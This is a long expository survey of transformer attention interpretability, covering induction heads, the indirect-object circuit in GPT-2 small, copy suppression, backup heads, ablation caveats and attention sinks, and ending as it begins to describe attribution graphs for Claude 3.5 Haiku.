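An induction head completes repeated sequences. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again later, the head raises the probability the model gives to B as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. Once "Mrs Dursley" has appeared, the model gives a higher probability to "D", the first piece of "Dursley", after a later "Mrs".

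The simplest version of the circuit pairs this head with a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The table shows separately what each head's QK and OV circuits do.

| Step | Head | Position | Part of the head | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous-token head | B | QK | Attends to the token just before B, which is A |
| 2 | Previous-token head | B | OV | Adds a mark to the residual stream at B that stands for "follows A" |
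| 3 | Induction head | Second A | QK | Matches its query, built from A, with the mark in the key at B |
| 4 | Induction head | Second A | OV | Copies B's identity and raises the logit of B |

In steps 3 and 4, the induction head uses different information from the same position. The match depends almost entirely on the mark left by the earlier head, while the copying depends on B's identity. The head links the second "Mrs" to "Dursley" because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier, and it would make the same link between any two tokens that had appeared in that order. A reader who sees this link as a dark cell in a heatmap could easily conclude instead that the head connects titles with surnames.

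Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism that can produce the same heatmap. In this mechanism, an earlier head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one in its query and so attends to B. This mechanism changes the induction head's query, whereas the first changes its keys.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how much of a real circuit the simple description covers. Adam Scherlis reported the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' work. In two-layer models without feed-forward networks, the group replaced the previous-token head's attention scores with ones that always selected the previous token. This recovered 99% of the performance the model lost without the head. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to the first token of the text and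 to exact matches of one token recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore depended on attention that neither rule describes.

### A test on random tokens

In ordinary text, a head might attend to a likely next word for reasons unrelated to repetition. Olsson and colleagues therefore generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times and ran the models on the result. Knowledge of language does not help with such a text, so a model can predict a token only by using the earlier copies.

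"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head as one that shows two properties on repeated random tokens. The first is prefix matching, where the head attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. The second is copying, where the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The second check was necessary because, in their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores. These heads attend where an induction head would, but make the model less likely to predict the token there. Olsson and colleagues listed them as an unexplained curiosity.

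### The sudden appearance of induction heads in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at many points during training. They asked whether induction heads account for in-context learning, which they defined as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats.

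The difference was below 0.15 nats until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same narrow window, when the training curve also had a visible bump. Models with one layer, which can't combine two heads in sequence, developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

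The models' predictions on the Harry Potter passage changed as we would expect from the circuit. After the window, the models were better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement. The models may have learned to combine layers in general at this point, which would have allowed other mechanisms to form as well. To test the connection, the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the job of two. They let each head mix the key at a token with the key at the token before it:

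new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, the key at B already contains information about A, so the previous-token head is unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This supports the idea that matching on the previous token is the important part of the mechanism, at least in small models.

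The most direct evidence came from over 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score, probably because the model became worse at predicting some tokens by other means and relied more on the context. In small models with feed-forward networks, the researchers considered the ablations only suggestive of how much the induction heads contribute. They did no ablations on the large models, where their evidence was mostly correlational.

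The main ablations froze the attention patterns, so they left out any effect a head has by changing where later heads attend. The previous-token head contributes in this way, so its measured effect in this kind of ablation would be small, even though the induction head can't work without it.

Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. They called the evidence for large models preliminary and indirect. They also found that, in a 40-layer model, some heads that passed the random-token test also translated between languages or matched abstract patterns, so induction heads could do more than literal copying.

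### Few-shot tasks depend more on other heads

Most researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean performing a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain "hot → cold" and "tall → short" and end with "fast →". Literal copying isn't enough here because the answer, "slow", does not appear in the prompt.

Other research had identified function vector heads, whose output summarises the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding this output to a model's internal vectors can make the model perform the task without any examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

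Induction heads were scored by their attention patterns on repeated random tokens, and function vector heads by intervention. For the intervention, a head's output was averaged over many prompts for one task. This average was then inserted as the model processed a prompt with shuffled answers, where "hot" might go with "short". The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer.

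The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score hardly overlapped. Seven models had no head in both groups, and the other five had an overlap of 5–15%. But the scores were related, since the strongest heads of either kind usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. Ablation results can therefore be misleading, because removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

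Yin and Steinhardt first removed heads by score alone, replacing each one's output with its average. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function vector heads reduced it further. They then repeated the test but kept any head that was in the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function vector heads still caused a large drop. They got similar results when they set the outputs to zero or swapped in the outputs of other heads.

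The result reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt the prediction of late tokens more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. The two kinds of head therefore matter for different abilities. This weakens the claim that induction heads explain in-context learning in general, because most people use that term to mean few-shot performance.

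Ablating a head in a finished model can't show whether the model needed that head earlier in training. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that models learn induction first because it is simpler, then build the more effective function vector mechanism from it.

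They also considered whether these heads do both induction and function vector work, which would lower their induction scores as their attention spread over more kinds of token. If so, function vector heads with no induction behaviour should matter less, but removing them still hurt few-shot accuracy considerably. A direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and check whether function vector heads still develop.

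### Induction in both directions

Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill them in over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right, and their attention has no causal mask. Catruna and Radoi (2026) studied small models of this type in *Induction in Both Directions* and found a version of the induction circuit that uses the words on both sides of a gap.

A next-token model can build its query from the current token. In a diffusion model, the position to be filled holds only the mask symbol, which carries no information about the answer, so the heads in the first layer have to supply the context. If the text contains "X A Y" in one place and "X [gap] Y" in another, one head copies information from the token to the left and another from the token to the right, at both A and the gap. Induction heads in the second layer match this copied information, attend from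 the gap to A and copy A.

Catruna and Radoi trained diffusion models and next-token models with one, two or three attention layers and no feed-forward networks. They tested each model on 256 random tokens followed by a copy, and scored it by how much the log probability of the correct token rose compared with text without repetition. Two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 nats when the copy the model had to read from came earlier in the text and 4.07 when it came later, which makes the correct token roughly 60 times as probable. As in the earlier work, one-layer models scored close to zero and the ability to copy appeared abruptly during training.

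The diffusion models' advantage over next-token models came entirely from seeing neighbours on both sides. When the researchers masked the neighbours on the right, the diffusion models scored 2.23, while the next-token models scored 3.46. With four neighbours visible on each side, the diffusion models scored 4.39.

In every run Catruna and Radoi analysed, one previous-token head and one next-token head in the first layer stood out. Removing either one from a two-layer model lowered the score by 1.6 to 2.5 nats. They also built prompts in which the left neighbour pointed to one answer and the right neighbour to another, and the models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer the right neighbour supported, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards the other. So the route through either head can determine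 the answer by itself. The experiments used models of at most three layers, and it remains uncertain whether large diffusion models work the same way.

### Choosing between two names

GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, tends to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The model reaches roughly 80% accuracy on it, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). A simple rule gives the right answer: find the two names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

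In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes that does this. They measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. The average was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name.

Their main tool was path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They paired each prompt with one in which no name repeats, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". They replaced one head's output with its output on the second prompt, but let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the query of a later head. All other heads kept their original outputs. If the correct name's lead changed, the connection between the two heads carried information about which name was repeated.

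The researchers began at the output and worked backwards. They first looked for heads that directly affected the names' logits and found the name movers. Next they looked for heads that changed the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the sentence. They then traced the values of the S-inhibition heads to heads that detect repeated names, and the keys of some of those to previous-token heads. The table numbers the layers from 0.

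| Class | Heads | Layers | Reads from → to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | 0 and 3 | First "John" → second "John" | A signal that the name has appeared before |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | 2 and 4 | First "John" → "went" | A mark at "went" that stands for "follows John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | 5 and 6 | "went" → second "John" | A signal that the name has appeared before |
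| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 7 and 8 | Second "John" → "to" | A change to the name movers' queries that steers them away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | 9 and 10 | "Mary" → "to" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 10 and 11 | "Mary" → "to" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | 9 to 11 | "Mary" → "to" | Little in a normal run, but more when the name movers are missing |

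For three of these classes, a heatmap doesn't show what the heads' output does. The induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", as they would in any repeated text. The circuit uses their output as a signal that "John" is a repeat, although the heatmap might lead an observer to expect them to predict "went". The S-inhibition heads attend from "to" to the second "John" and make "John" a less likely answer, but their heatmap could suggest that the model is about to output "John". The negative name movers have nearly the same heatmap as the name movers but the opposite effect on the answer.

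The name movers are easier to interpret. They put much of their attention on "Mary" and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, so their attention weights roughly measure support for a name. But their pattern shows only the last step of the circuit. It does not show that the model chose "Mary" by detecting that "John" appeared twice.

### Scoring the circuit

To check their account, Wang and colleagues kept the circuit and replaced each other head's output with its average over the prompts with three different names. They then applied three criteria.

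**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. The circuit's logit difference was about 3.1, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

**Completeness** means that the circuit and the full model still agree after researchers remove the same heads from both. Testing for it can reveal missing parts that a faithfulness test overlooks. Suppose two heads can each produce a lead of 3, but the second acts only when the first is absent. A circuit that contains only the first head looks perfectly faithful. If researchers remove that head from both, the circuit's lead falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3. The name-choosing circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently.

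**Minimality** is the criterion that every head in the circuit is necessary. To test it, the researchers looked for a case where removing each head made a difference, usually after removing other heads with the same role. Every head made some difference, though for several it was small.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the criteria supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it. This definition of faithfulness is narrower than the one used in the debate about attention weights, because a circuit could score similarly to the full model while producing the answer in a different way.

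### Heads that lower the right answer

The two negative name movers were a puzzle because they work against the correct answer. In 2023 Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues offered an explanation in *Copy Suppression*, which studies one of these heads, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary text as well as on sentences with two names.

They found that the head acts when earlier layers already predict a token that appears earlier in the text. Its QK circuit matches the prediction to that earlier appearance, and its OV circuit then lowers the token's logit. In the example, the name movers have raised the logit of "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and partly reverses the increase. They named this behaviour copy suppression and found that it accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect.

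Models copy a lot from their context, and copying is often wrong. A head that reduces confidence in copied tokens improves predictions on average, even though it makes them worse on a task where the copied token is always correct. On the name task alone, the head seems to have no useful purpose, which shows the limits of studying a head on one task.

Copy suppression can also complicate interventions. If a researcher removes a name mover, "Mary" has a smaller lead, so the negative head suppresses it less. This partly offsets the removal and makes the name mover seem less important than it was.

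### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the model's lead for "Mary" fell by only about 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Eight other heads, called backup name movers, had contributed little before but now attended to "Mary" and raised its logit. The researchers suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, had encouraged the model to develop these replacements.

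The name movers supplied most of the direct support for "Mary", but judged by ablation alone they would have seemed nearly useless. Compensation by other heads may also partly explain why Michel and colleagues could remove most heads of a translation model one at a time without a significant loss, although they didn't test for it.

Path patching avoids the problem by keeping the backup heads from responding. But it creates a combination of activations that might never occur in a normal run, so its results need separate confirmation.

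### Circuit scores depend on the ablation method

The 87% figure depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the rest of the model. Their replacement outputs came from prompts of the same form with three different names, so they still contain everything the prompts have in common, including the fact that a person's name should come next. The experiment removes only information about which name appears twice.

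Setting the outputs to zero would remove both kinds of information. The same 26 heads might then do much worse, because they would also have to make the model produce a name. A circuit that passes the first test explains how the model chooses between two names, but it may omit heads needed to fully explain the sentence.

In 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders examined faithfulness scores for several published circuits. They found that the scores changed considerably with seemingly minor details, such as the kind of replacement value and whether the researcher removes whole components or only the connections between them. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same method.

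### What the position signal contains

Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two kinds of signal, one about the identity of the repeated name and one about its position. They could not determine how the model represented the position.

Later experiments on GPT-2 small found that the model tracks whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". Researchers broke the outputs of the layers with induction heads into features and removed them one at a time. The few features whose removal had a large effect responded to a repeated name that had previously appeared on one side of "and".

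They then tested this idea without relying on the features. At the second "John", they replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from a prompt that had other names and extra filler text, but had the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93% of its lead, measured against the effect of setting those outputs to zero. In a second test, the replacement prompt differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", and the model kept only about 43%. The signal therefore depends mostly on the word "and", and the name's absolute position and its distance from the repeat matter little.

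This discovery also changed the description of the S-inhibition heads. If the repeated name came after "and", as in the example with Mary and John, the heads reduce attention to the name in that position. If it came before, they increase attention to the name after "and", which is the correct answer. So "inhibition" describes only part of what they do. An induction head's attention pattern would not distinguish these cases, because in both the head attends to the token after the name's first appearance.

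### Different circuits for different prompts

Most studies of the name task average over many prompts, which can hide differences between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, starts with a head that attends strongly from one token to another and divides the query and key vectors into contributions from earlier components. It removes the most influential contributions one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there. ACC++ then repeats this for each earlier head involved.

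Franco and colleagues balanced their prompts across both orders of the two names and 15 wordings. For the prompts that each model completed correctly, they grouped similar circuits together. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order of the names. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed more groups, which followed the wording. Two models can therefore solve the same task with circuits that vary in different ways, and a single average circuit wouldn't describe either well.

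The difference in GPT-2 small is clearest at head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers. It attends to the correct name in both groups of prompts, but in response to very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 6 in layer 8 writes a matching signal at "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, it can't be the second item, so the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. This agrees with the earlier experiments on the role of "and", which used a different method.

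The heatmap of this name mover would look similar for both groups. It would show that the head attends to the right name, but not that the model found the name in two different ways. An explanation tested on only one order of names could have failed on the other.

Language models wrote the descriptions of the signals and also judged whether each description fitted the texts that activated its signal better than random texts. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The descriptions are therefore suggestive, and many signals have no reliable description. The method also stops when it reaches a signal from a feed-forward network, so it doesn't explain how the network produced that signal.

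Franco and colleagues also ran the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The model used many of the same heads in all four languages, but some of the signals between heads were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation was 0.83 for grammatical distance and 0.88 for distance on the family tree, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

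## Attention sinks, where a high weight can carry almost nothing

In the name-choosing circuit, the name movers' weights roughly measured support for a name. Much of the attention in a large language model goes instead to tokens that contribute very little. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where the weight fell in Mistral-7B, an openly released model with 1,024 heads, as it read passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Over 102,400 reading positions, 59.8% of all attention went to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention on almost any input. The share was 84% at layer 2 and 35–39% at layers 0 and 13. (About half of the remaining attention went to the current token or the 64 tokens before it.)

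Oskin's broad definition of a sink includes the start-of-text token, the first 64 positions of each passage, line breaks, and any token that received more than 5% of the passage's attention. The last rule could include a content word that was relevant to many positions. But the first token alone received 46.7% of the attention in a model trained at Alibaba and described in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

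### From BERT's separator to the first token

Clark and colleagues had already seen the pattern in BERT. Each input contained two separator tokens, about one token in 64, yet these received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to a separator worked as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, for heads whose function didn't apply to the current word. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators had almost no effect on BERT's predictions. The separators also probably weren't collecting information about the passage for other heads to read, since that would require heads to attend widely across the passage when they processed a separator, and over 90% of their weight there went to the separators themselves.

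Their hypothesis left a puzzle, because a head that puts most of its weight on a token would normally copy a lot from it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) resolved this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* by multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector. Elhage and colleagues later used the same correction when they drew patterns.

In BERT, separator tokens had large attention weights, but their contributions were mostly small. The larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), while for ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also reduced the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so a heatmap of the weights would not show this effect.

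Length alone can still be a poor measure, because two long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel. *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore multiplies the attention weight by the relative size of the value vector and by how closely its direction matches the head's output. By this measure too, the first token in large language models contributes very little despite its large weight.

The name "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), in which Xiao, Tian and colleagues tried to run chatbots on conversations of unlimited length. A Transformer's store of keys and values grows with the text, so the obvious way to save memory is to keep only those of the most recent tokens. When Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, the model failed as soon as the first tokens dropped out of the store. They measured this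 with perplexity, which is e to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Keys and values kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| First 4 tokens and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked nearly as well as the original words, so the model needed something at the start of the text, but its content mattered little. Removing the first tokens hurt some models less than others. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from about 12 to 18.

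### Where spare attention goes

Xiao and colleagues traced the failure to the softmax, which must put a head's full weight somewhere even when the head has nothing useful to add. A sink with a value close to zero shrinks the output by taking weight from other tokens, as "Beats" does in the head worked by hand. Suppose a sink has a score of 6 and 100 other tokens each have a score of 0. The sink gets a weight of 0.80, so deleting it makes the head write the average of the other values five times as strongly, which never happened in training.

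Early tokens work well as sinks because the causal mask makes them visible to every later position. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training models of 160 million parameters with an extra learned token at the start of every text. These models needed only that token to stay stable, while ordinary models of the same size needed several initial tokens.

An attention sink can form on something other than a token. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), researchers gave each head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the head's output. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and the models performed about as well as before.

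One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text token, which acts as the sink. Most rows of the head's heatmap show the second case. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), the start token has the smallest value vector in the example and the apostrophe has the largest.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how GPT-2 sends this attention to the first position. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position's embedding into a vector with a few very large entries. In later layers, the key matrices turn those entries into a key matching the part of each head's query that is the same for every token. The first position therefore gets a high attention score from every position.

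In the middle and later layers of the unmodified model, the first position received 56.3% of attention from tokens in the second half of the text. Replacing its position embedding with that of the second position cut this share to 1.7%, while erasing the first word's embedding barely changed it, leaving it at 56.1%. But many other models lack one or more of these components and still have sinks, so different architectures must produce sinks in different ways.

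Interventions confirm that where a head puts this weight matters even when the value there doesn't. Oskin took the weight that a Mistral head had put on sinks and spread it evenly over the latest 64 tokens. In the two layers tested, this did more damage than switching the head off.

Many heads that attend mostly to the first token can also be removed with little effect. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing those with the most attention on the first token had almost no effect on accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing many at once did more harm. Pruning 25% of Llama-3.1-8B in this way lowered average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests from 67.3% to 63.1% and raised perplexity from 7.7 to 20.6. The researchers also chose the heads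 by their attention on MMLU questions, and a head that is idle there may be active on other text. Ran-Milo and colleagues' other work cites a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to varied tokens in computer code but almost only to the first position in Wikipedia text.

### A task that softmax can't do without a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that sinks are unavoidable for at least one kind of task, so they are not always just a by-product of training. Each sequence in the task begins with a start token that has no content. Every later token has random content, and one of them is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average content of all the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. At every other token it must output zero. If the contents are 4, 2 and 6 and the last token is the trigger,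 the correct outputs are 0, 0 and 4.

Suppose a one-layer softmax model solves this without a sink. At the token with content 2, it must put substantial weight on the 4, the 2 or both. Its output there has to be zero, so the values of the tokens given substantial weight must be close to zero. (The proof uses shorter sequences to rule out values that merely cancel.) But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where the answer depends on the 4 and the 2. If their values are close to zero, the head can't distinguish a sequence with a 4 from one with a 5, and it must get at least one of them wrong. A model with a sink avoids this by putting the weight on the start token, whose value can be zero because it has no content.

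By the theorem, for any small ε and δ there is an error level η such that, if a one-layer softmax model has a worst-case error of at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the sequences it gives the start token a weight of at least 1 − ε at all non-trigger positions. For models with several layers, the guarantee is much weaker and is only that there is a sink in at least one layer at one non-trigger position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head put almost no weight on the start token while others had strong sinks.

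Ran-Milo then replaced the softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to 0 and leaves positive scores unchanged. The weights no longer have to sum to 1, so a head can give every token a weight of 0. Ran-Milo constructed a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the start token, and trained ReLU models also solved it without sinks. This is good evidence that the sum-to-1 rule causes sinks in heads that act only when a cue appears, such as Gemma's apostrophe head. It doesn't show how many of a large model's sinks come from such heads.

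### Sinks that switch a head off and sinks that broadcast

Image models complicate this explanation. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied DINOv2, a Vision Transformer that Meta trained without labels. About 2% of its patches, usually in plain background areas, had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others and stood out in the attention maps. These patches held little information about their own part of the picture. A simple classifier identified a patch's position from its vector 41.7% of the time for normal patches and 22.8% of the time for these outliers.

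The outliers held more information about the image as a whole than normal patches did. A classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17.1% of the time from one randomly chosen normal patch and 79.1% of the time from one outlier. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. Attention to a sink of this sort could therefore carry useful information.

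Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that a single model can contain two kinds of sink. Some switch a head off, as in Gemma's apostrophe head. Others broadcast, adding the same vector to every position that reads them. Both appear in a heatmap as a dark vertical stripe, so the researchers used two measurements to tell them apart.

**Value size** is the length of the sink's value vector relative to those of ordinary tokens. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token can write almost nothing only if that token's value vector is close to zero.

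**The rank of the update** is the number of independent directions among the vectors a head writes across all positions. If every position attends to the same token with a weight near 1, each position receives nearly the same vector, so the rank is close to 1. In broadcasting, the token's value vector is of normal size and the update has a rank near 1.

In the largest DINOv2 model, the sinks fell into two clusters. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than 0.2 times the normal length. Those in the deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and updates with a rank of about 1. Fesser and colleagues then changed either the sink's value vector or the attention it received, and measured the effect on the patch vectors in the final layer.

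| Change | Sink that switches a head off | Sink that broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use the head's average sink value, or one from another image | Little effect | Fairly small effect |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large effect | Large effect |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large effect | Large effect |

Removing attention to the sink was disruptive in both cases, so masking can't distinguish them, but setting the value to zero can. If a value from another image works almost as well, the vector the sink broadcasts must be largely the same for every image, at least in the heads tested. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that these sinks mainly pass on a summary of the image, although Darcet and colleagues did use classifiers to find such information in outlier patches.

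In language models with a causal mask, the first token can read only itself, so it can't hold any information about the text that follows. Any vector it passes to later tokens must be the same for all texts that begin with that token. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit by letting the start token read the whole prompt in one layer. The sink became weaker, and later layers attended more to the content of the prompt. Average accuracy on four image-and-text tests rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points in the four models tested.

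### Registers and gates

Darcet and colleagues gave the image model a separate place for this storage by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarding them at the output. The outliers disappeared from the image patches, and the attention maps became smoother. Adding registers to DINOv2 raised the score of an existing method for finding objects without labels from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset. With OpenCLIP, another vision model, the score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to get a similar effect without retraining, by editing the activity of the neurons that create the outliers.

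Registers make attention maps cleaner but don't remove the sinks. Fesser and colleagues found that registers took over most of the sink attention from the patches. Most of these register sinks switched heads off and a smaller group broadcast, as sinks did without registers. With registers, a map drawn only over the image patches leaves out much of the head's attention.

Gated attention instead lets a head write nothing without using a sink. After the head computes its weighted average, the model multiplies it by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that it calculates from the current token:

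gated output(i) = σ(x_i · w) × Σ_j α_ij v_j

Here w is a learned vector for that head. A gate near 0 makes the head's output close to zero, whatever its attention weights are. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants and got the best results with a separate gate for each number in the head's output. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this reduced perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8. Training also became more stable. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

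Gating removed only one kind of sink when Fesser and colleagues tried it in a vision model. Sinks that switch heads off fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The researchers then added a separate route for sharing information between positions and a training penalty on sharing it through attention, which brought broadcasting sinks down to 0.53 per image with the gate still in place. Using the new route without the gate left the fewest broadcasting sinks, 0.04 per image, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 60.2% to 54.9%, so fewer sinks don't necessarily make a better model. Similarly, in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), weakening the sink in language models helped, but removing it completely made performance worse.

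These remedies also change what a heatmap can show. A gate isn't part of the attention pattern, so a head may have a large weight on a content word and still write nothing. In one gated model in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), the first token kept 7.1% of the attention and had a value of ordinary size, but the gate blocked it. Another model in the same study had an extra score in the softmax with no token attached. The spare weight went to that extra slot, so attention to the first token fell from 6.0% to 0.5%, and the weights on the real tokens no longer add up to 1.

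### Checking a heatmap for sinks

A simple check is to run the head on several unrelated texts. If the dark column in the attention map stays on the first token, a separator or a line break in all of them, it is probably a sink. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector, and by the gate if the model has one, then shows how much the head writes. If the column fades, the head was mostly writing nothing at those positions. If the column stays dark and every position receives nearly the same vector, that suggests a broadcast. Setting the sink's value to zero then tests whether the rest of the model depends on it.

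Deleting the sink's column makes the other weights easier to see, but rescaling them can make an idle head look active. Suppose a head puts 0.96 of its weight on the first token, 0.03 on "Music" and 0.01 on "is". Dropping the first column and rescaling the others to sum to 1 gives "Music" a weight of 0.75, so the head appears to attend strongly to the company's name.

Removing the sink inside the model can be similarly misleading. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that, in models that take both images and text, removing a sink among the image tokens shifted its attention to the sink in the text, not to the object in question. The answers stayed nearly the same while the attention map changed, which could cause errors in any tool that uses the map to crop the image or locate an object.

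## Why a head attends where it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Checking for sinks can show that a head takes information from a content word, but not why it attended to that word rather than another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied this question in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was released the year before and is much larger than GPT-2 small. To do this, they broke queries and keys into recognisable concepts.

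### What the attribution graphs of March 2025 left out

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead a model from a prompt to its next token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built these graphs from features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that each tend to stand for one recognisable concept, such as "this token is a first name". Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the feed-forward layers using a large dictionary of features. The dictionary for Haiku had up to 30 million features, of which about a hundred are active at any one token.

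Each edge in the graph measures how much one feature adds to another. To make these amounts add up exactly, the researchers froze the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues had suggested, and replaced the feed-forward layers with the second network. The graph shows that a feature at one word influenced a feature at another, but not which heads carried the influence or why they linked those two words.

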